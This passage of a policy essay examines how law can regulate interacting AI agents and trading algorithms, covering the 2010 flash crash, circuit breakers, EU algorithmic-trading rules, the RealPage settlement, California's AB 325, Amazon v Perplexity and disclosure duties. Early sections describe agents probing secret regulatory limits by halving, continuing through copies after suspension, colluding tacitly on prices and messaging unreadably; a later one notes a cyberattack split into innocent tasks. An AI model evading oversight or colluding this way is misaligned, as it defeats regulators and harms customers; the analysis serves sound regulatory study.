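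Secrecy makes such calculations harder. The notices Pierucci and colleagues' agents received named the kinds of behaviour the monitor looked for but gave no trigger levels. A government has less freedom to withhold such details, because people can't be expected to obey a law they aren't allowed to read. The legal theorist Lon Fuller made publication one of the basic requirements of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Secrecy can also hide mistakes. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives*, American courts have found serious flaws in breathalysers and their software, but defendants struggle to get to see the code.

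Governments often avoid this problem by publishing the duty and hiding only how they enforce it. Drivers know the speed limit but not how far above it the police will start issuing tickets. This is fair because anyone who stays within the published limit won't get a ticket. The same approach would work for a limit on messages or orders, but it would work for tacit collusion only if the law also gave sellers a published limit to stay within.

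Agents may be able to discover hidden limits. Suppose a secret limit is between 1 and 1,000 messages a second. An agent can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and find the limit in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. If the regulator suspends the agent, its owner can continue with a copy. The regulator could choose a new limit at random each day and publish only the range, such as 80 to 120. This would keep the law public and make the exact limit harder to exploit, though a cautious firm would have to stay below 80 every day.

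### Old difficulties and new ones

Most of these difficulties exist in other areas of law, so they don't show that AI interactions are impossible to regulate. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep their prices high by watching each other's signs, and competition law had trouble with this long before software set prices.

| Difficulty | Where it already exists | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
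| Identifying who is bound | Owners close a company and open another to avoid penalties | Owners can copy, merge or delete agents in seconds |
| Combined harm | Many cars together cause smog | Agents built on the same model may all react in the same way |
| Speed | Automated trading outpaces people | Purchases, negotiations and attacks can too |
| Territory | Websites sell across borders | Agents can choose foreign partners without anyone noticing |
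| Readable records | Criminals use code words | Agents may communicate in ways that nobody designed or can read |
| Doubtful words | Courts argue over what counts as a vehicle | "Agree" and "intend" were written with people in mind |
| Gaming limits | Taxpayers keep their income just below a threshold | Agents can test a hidden limit many times at little cost |

Copying is probably the most distinctive problem, because penalties usually work only if the offender still exists when they are imposed. Copying also makes hidden limits easier to probe. Legislators can reduce both problems by putting duties on owners, if they can find the owners. Unreadable messages between agents may be a harder problem, since an owner who can't understand them can't explain them to a regulator.

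Some interaction rules avoid most of these difficulties. For example, "No agent shall disable another agent's off-switch" prohibits an act that one agent can commit alone, and an investigator can check whether it happened. Rules are much harder to draft when each act is lawful and the harm comes from the combination.

### Ways to write better rules

A standard of reasonable care would cover surprises such as the mismatched temperature scales in the flower case. It's much less clear what the standard would require of the two sellers. Cutting the price would help customers, but the law doesn't usually require sellers to charge less than customers are willing to pay.

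A legislature could instead set the aim in a statute and leave the numerical limits to an agency, which can revise them faster. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold in this way. For interactions, the agency could also publish an official program for applying each limit, with test cases. Every firm would then count messages the same way, avoiding the differences that arose among the 52 programmers in the speed-limit experiment. That experiment also suggests that the agency shouldn't leave this work entirely to contractors, since choices that look technical can decide who has broken the law.

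Expiry dates would help with rules that are likely to become outdated. If a limit on agents' orders lapsed after three years unless the legislature renewed it, somebody would have to check whether it still worked. Expiry dates suit numerical limits better than basic prohibitions, since a ban on attacking hospitals doesn't become outdated. But a divided legislature might let a good rule lapse, and firms that expected this would have less reason to invest in complying.

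A regulator can enforce limits on measurable quantities without knowing why agents behave as they do. In the two-seller example, the law could make a seller wait before responding to a rival's price cut. If the wait is *d* days, the seller that cuts its price gains 400*d* before the rival can respond, then loses 50 a day. For a seller that looks a year ahead, the cut pays if 400*d* is more than 50 × (365 − *d*), so the wait has to be at least 41 days. For a seller that looks only 30 days ahead, four days are enough.

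The regulator can't easily know how far ahead sellers look, and a long delay could bankrupt a rival that had no customers for six weeks. An agency with delegated powers could try short delays of different lengths in different regions, compare the sellers' margins, and let the rule expire if customers were no better off.

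## Rules that have been written for interacting machines

Stock exchanges had to deal with programs that react to one another long before firms began connecting AI agents, and their rules are the most developed. Legislators and courts have also begun to address pricing software, contracts made by machines, shopping agents and chatbots. The rules differ in whom they bind, what they measure and who can halt the machines, and these differences help explain which ones work.

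### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, the company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

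That instruction could make a fall in prices worse. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. If this raised the volume to 20,000, the selling program would try to sell 1,800, even though no new investors had arrived to buy them. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

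The fall spread to shares as many automated traders stopped buying. More than 20,000 share trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Fernández Ashman and colleagues put the fall in market value at nearly a trillion dollars. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover.

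A market-wide trading halt had existed since 1988 but was not triggered that day, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* notes. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, and the halt required a fall of at least 10%.

The crash was close to emergent harm, but one trader, Navinder Sarao in London, did break the law that day. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders he meant to cancel, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The fund company's program and the high-speed traders' programs did what their owners had designed them to do.

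### Three American controls

American regulators now rely on controls at three levels: the broker, the single share and the whole market.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers' software to check every order before it reaches an exchange and reject any that are far too large, wrongly priced or beyond the customer's credit limit. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate under the rule and fined it $12 million.

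Price bands limit how far a share's price can move. For the largest companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and for most other shares it is 10%. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the trades at a penny.

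The bands can worsen price swings when many shares hit them at once. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders value a fund partly from the prices of the shares it holds, so the pauses made some funds harder to value, and their prices moved further.

The last control halts the whole market. The SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Suppose the index closed yesterday at 6,000:

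1. Before trading opens, the exchanges convert the percentages into index levels of 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.
2. At 11:00 a.m. the index falls to 5,580. Trading in shares, options and stock-index futures stops across the country for 15 minutes. No official has to decide anything.
3. At 11:15 trading can resume. If the index rises and then falls through 5,580 again, trading continues, because Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the 7% halt can happen only once a day.
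4. If the index reaches 5,220 before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes. After 3:25, neither of the first two triggers halts the market.
5. If the index reaches 4,800 at any time, the market closes for the day.

The current triggers would probably have stopped trading in the flash crash, since the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below its previous close at its lowest point, well before 3:25 p.m. The exchanges have used them four times, all in March 2020 and all at the 7% level. The index still ended 12% down after the halt on 16 March. Investors had good reason to sell shares at the start of the pandemic, and a halt only gives them time to think, so the fall doesn't show that the halt failed. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts, so the evidence that they helped is weaker than the evidence that they worked as designed.

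### Halts that made things worse

China introduced a similar halt on 4 January 2016, with triggers much closer together. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Once the first halt ended, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell at once. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the rule, four trading days after it began.

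A halt can also do harm if it covers only part of a market. Currencies trade between banks and on many separate platforms, and nobody can halt trading on all of them. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then recovered much of the loss. An exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in its sterling futures during the fall. A report from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found that the pause may have added to the problem, because some dealers' software relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them.

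### Europe's rules on algorithmic trading

The EU puts more duties on the firms that run the programs. Since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has had to notify its regulator, test its programs and monitor them as they trade, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading. Each order has to carry codes that identify the algorithm and the person responsible, so investigators can tell whose program placed it.

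The EU also limits messages, which few other laws on automated systems do. Each exchange must cap the ratio of a firm's orders to its completed trades. The ratio is orders divided by trades, minus one, so a firm that sends 10,000 orders and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 99. The exchange counts all of a firm's orders together, so a firm can't evade the cap by running copies of a program.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 tested controls of this kind in Britain, which had kept most of the EU's rules after leaving. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in several countries briefly fell. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.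 Together, the controls and the trader's cancellation stopped more than 99% of the order, and the regulators had no difficulty finding out who was responsible.

### Rents and other prices

An exchange can compare a share's price with its price five minutes earlier, but a competition authority has no measure that simple, because a high price isn't illegal in itself. Recent American measures therefore regulate the data and conduct involved in setting prices.

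RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used private information from competing landlords about rents and leases to push rents up. The two sides settled in November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026.

According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old, and those models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. According to a Justice Department filing,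 RealPage also may not survey landlords for private data or help them discuss pricing strategies. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) reported that a monitor will check compliance for three years.

These terms are much easier to enforce than a ban on excessive rents. The monitor can check from the date on a lease record whether it is 12 months old. But to show that a rent of $2,000 is $100 too high, the monitor would have to estimate what the landlords would have charged if they had competed properly.

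LivCor, a landlord in the same case, accepted a final judgment in the summer of 2026 that also covers harmless pieces of information that become revealing in combination. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines competitively sensitive information as data about a property that could reasonably be used to determine rents, supply or demand, either "individually or when aggregated" with data from other properties. A landlord therefore can't defend a disclosure by arguing that one number reveals little.

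Critics think the RealPage settlement restricts too little. Common Dreams quotes one, Hepner, as saying that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". For example, a program could read every advertised rent in a city each night and recommend that each landlord match the others. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, written from the landlords' side, likewise advises them that they can mostly carry on as before. Gail Slater, who led the government's side, called the settlement "as good as any relief we would get".

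California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and both public and private data. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", defined as any methodology "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to recommend or influence prices (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*). The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the recommended price.

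| What the sellers do | RealPage settlement | AB 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing landlords feed current private rents into RealPage's software | Bars RealPage from using the data to set competitors' rents | Illegal if they conspire or somebody coerces them |
| The same landlords use software that reads only advertised rents | Largely allowed | Illegal if they conspire or somebody coerces them |
| A software supplier forces shops to adopt its recommended prices | Doesn't apply to other suppliers | Illegal, if the software uses competitors' data |
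| Two shops' separate programs each learn not to undercut the other | Doesn't apply | Probably legal |

California's law on common pricing algorithms defines the software broadly but forbids only a few acts. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may therefore forbid little that wasn't already illegal. According to a legislative analysis described in Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the law doesn't affect a firm that uses its own pricing software.

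Language models make that exemption less clear. Suppose two shops each build a pricing agent on the same commercial model, and each agent watches the other shop's prices. Each shop could say that its agent is its own software, but a court could also find that both shops use the same methodology with competitor data. Even then, customers would have to prove conspiracy or coercion, and two agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiments may keep prices high without either.

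The most useful change in AB 325 may be the procedural one that a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by each seller. More cases should therefore reach the stage where courts make sellers hand over documents, perhaps including their agents' notes and instructions. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it isn't yet clear whether federal courts will apply the easier test. Even where they do, evidence that two agents independently avoided a price war would help the sellers' defence.

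### Contracts that no person reads

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which addresses the more basic question of whether two programs can make a contract. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on who is treated as having taken each automated step. Otherwise, the step counts as the act of whoever uses the system for that purpose. A company can't disclaim a step just because the result was unexpected, but the other side can't rely on an action if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or should have known.

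A Singapore case that predates the model law shows how hard that exception is to apply to machines. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 as almost the only seller. The program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. B2C2's program couldn't know that the buyers had made a mistake, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what its programmer had known and intended. In 2020 a majority found that the programmer hadn't known of a mistake and held that Quoine had broken its contract. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

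This approach works less well for an AI agent, because the programmer may not have chosen the agent's pricing method. A court could ask what the firm running the agent should have noticed. Still, contract rules are fairly easy to draft, since they only have to decide which of two identifiable parties bears the consequences of an unexpected result. In the flower case, the model law would help a court decide which companies had contracts with one another, but not which of them should have included a unit of temperature. It also doesn't protect people outside the contract.

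### Shopping agents in somebody else's shop

Online shops also have to decide whether to admit other companies' agents. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can enter a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies visiting software and would have let Amazon block the assistant.

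Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. The judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

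On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". On the facts before the court, the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, using the customer's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. They said they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

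On 10 September the court refused to reconsider its decision (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A software trade association had supported Amazon, arguing that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, similarly says that a court may decide a company is itself acting if it does enough to help its users' agents, but that nobody knows how much help is enough.

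The case continues on narrower grounds. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of the new claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Because the appeals court's reasoning depended on whose computer contacted Amazon, the law could treat two versions of one product differently even if customers can't tell them apart.

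Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract law, because the Ninth Circuit noted that the company can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In September it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

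Amazon has the authority to bar an agent from its shop, but it can do so only if it recognises the agent. A law requiring shopping agents to identify themselves would solve this practical problem and be simple to write. It would also help large shops exclude useful competitors. The Ninth Circuit thought that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". Legislators would therefore have to decide when a shop may refuse an agent that has identified itself. They might, for example, let a shop refuse an agent because it is insecure but not because it compares prices.

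### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Rules that protect a person from one machine have been easier to write. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this duty. The maximum fine for breaching it is the same as for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

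China's rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The government's December 2025 draft required services to tell users that they were talking to AI, show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. Like Anthropic's withdrawal of its models from everyone in June, this suggests that a company may drop a service if it is too much trouble to work out who may use it and how.

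A duty to disclose avoids most of the obstacles to drafting interaction rules. It requires a company to do one thing for one person, which the company can do alone. An inspector can check compliance by starting a conversation. The duty protects a company's customers even if every other company ignores it. A duty not to cause a shortage has none of these advantages, because a shortage depends on what every hospital orders.

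The duty also has limited effects. People who know they are talking to AI may still believe false things it tells them, and the duty doesn't cover dealings between machines. If a customer's agent phones a restaurant to book a table and the restaurant's agent answers, the Act doesn't require either to disclose anything, because no person is on the line. But the customer's agent can't know whether a person will answer, so its developer will probably make it announce itself every time. A duty towards people may therefore provide some of the identification that agents need from one another.

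### General rules for agents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. The deadline is usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But the amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little to apply to until then.

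Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for assuming that one system causes an incident on one occasion. They worry about harm from several systems and harm that builds up from many small acts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude in a cyberattack by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks that didn't reveal their purpose. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report, although they may be the only people who see more than one company's part in an event.

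The Commission could address much of this criticism without changing the Act. Guidance can't add duties, but the Act's definition of a serious incident already includes indirect harm. The guidance could state that an AI system indirectly leads to harm if it contributes through its interactions with other systems, and the form could include a space for listing those systems. A provider would still need to know what the other systems had done.

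In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit what each agent can access, keep named people accountable, choose points at which a person must approve an action, and test agents together as well as separately. The advice to test agents together addresses interactions more directly than the American frontier laws do. But an organisation can test only the agents it has, so this advice works best where one organisation runs the whole system.

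The US standards institute NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Such standards are voluntary, but they can still acquire legal force. A bank might refuse to deal with agents that don't meet them, or a court might find a company careless for ignoring them. The flower wholesaler's lawyer would have a much easier case if a NIST standard required a unit with every measurement.

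### A telephone line between governments

No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese systems. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced regular talks and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. A channel is easier to set up than a treaty, partly because the governments could agree to communicate without first agreeing on what they were communicating about.

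A channel could prevent a mistaken retaliation. In the earlier example of the power grid, American officials could ask Chinese officials whether the scan was an attack before the American system responded. This would work only if the system waited for the answer, which might take hours, and if the Chinese officials knew what their country's agents were doing. OpenAI took four days to trace the July attack to its own agents, and a government asking every company in its country could take longer.

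Governments can also decline calls, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Rules like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, could be a useful addition. The agreement forbids specific acts between warships, such as simulating an attack by aiming guns at the other side, and requires the navies to meet every year to review complaints. A captain can obey these rules without trusting the other captain, and both crews can see whether a gun is pointing at them. An equivalent for AI might forbid agents to enter the other country's hospital or power networks, but compliance would be harder to verify because the victim may not know who is responsible.

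### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who is bound | What is measured | Who can halt the machines | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price bands and market halts | Exchanges and everyone trading on them | Price changes over five minutes or a day | The exchanges, automatically | Operated as designed in 2020; bands caused problems in 2015 |
| US broker checks | Brokers | Size, price and credit for each order | The broker | Useful, but failed at Knight Capital |
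| EU trading rules | Trading firms and exchanges | Orders, trades and alert times | The firm or the exchange | Similar British controls stopped most of Citigroup's error |
| RealPage settlement | One software supplier | Source, age and area of data | No emergency halt; a monitor checks compliance | Too recent to judge; allows public data |
| AB 325 | Users and suppliers of shared pricing software | Nothing numerical; courts look for conspiracy or coercion | No emergency halt; a court can order a firm to stop | Too recent to judge; misses tacit collusion |
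| UNCITRAL model law | Parties to a contract, where enacted | What they could reasonably expect | Nobody | Depends on countries enacting it |
| Amazon's terms of service | Amazon's customers | Whether an agent is present | Amazon, if it recognises the agent | Muse blocked; Perplexity case continues |
| EU and Chinese rules on dealings with people | Providers | Mainly whether people are told they are dealing with AI | The provider or a regulator | In force for only a few months |
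| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm | The duty is only to report | Mostly postponed |
| Singapore and NIST | Nobody, unless others require compliance | Varies | The organisation running the agents | Too recent to judge |
| US-China channel | Two governments, politically | No common measure announced | Each government, in its own territory | Untested in public |

The trading rules have the longest record, and three features seem to explain much of their success. Trading takes place in a closed venue where the exchange decides who may enter, the exchange can detect danger by measuring a quantity such as price, and it can stop everyone at once. The sterling crash supports this explanation, because currency dealers also had a measurable price but no common venue, and a halt in one place may have made matters worse elsewhere.

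These features aren't enough by themselves. China's stock market had all three in January 2016, and the halt failed within a week because the triggers were badly chosen. Regulators elsewhere had years of price data and previous crashes to learn from. A regulator of agents would have much less experience when choosing its first limits, and would be wise to test them on a small market and expect to change them.

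Not every interaction rule needs all three features. A duty to disclose works without a venue or an emergency halt because one company can comply alone. The RealPage settlement has no closed venue either, but many landlords share one supplier, so the court can restrict what passes among them by binding that supplier. The three features matter most when individually lawful acts combine to do harm. The hospitals would have all three if they ordered through one wholesaler, but two shops with separate websites and pricing agents would not.

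With so few cases, the exchanges' success may have other explanations. Traders need licences or licensed brokers, and most of them profit from an orderly market, so they have reason to support the rules. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, they cancelled the trades priced at least 60% away from normal. A drug wholesaler couldn't undo the harm to patients who had already gone without their medicine.
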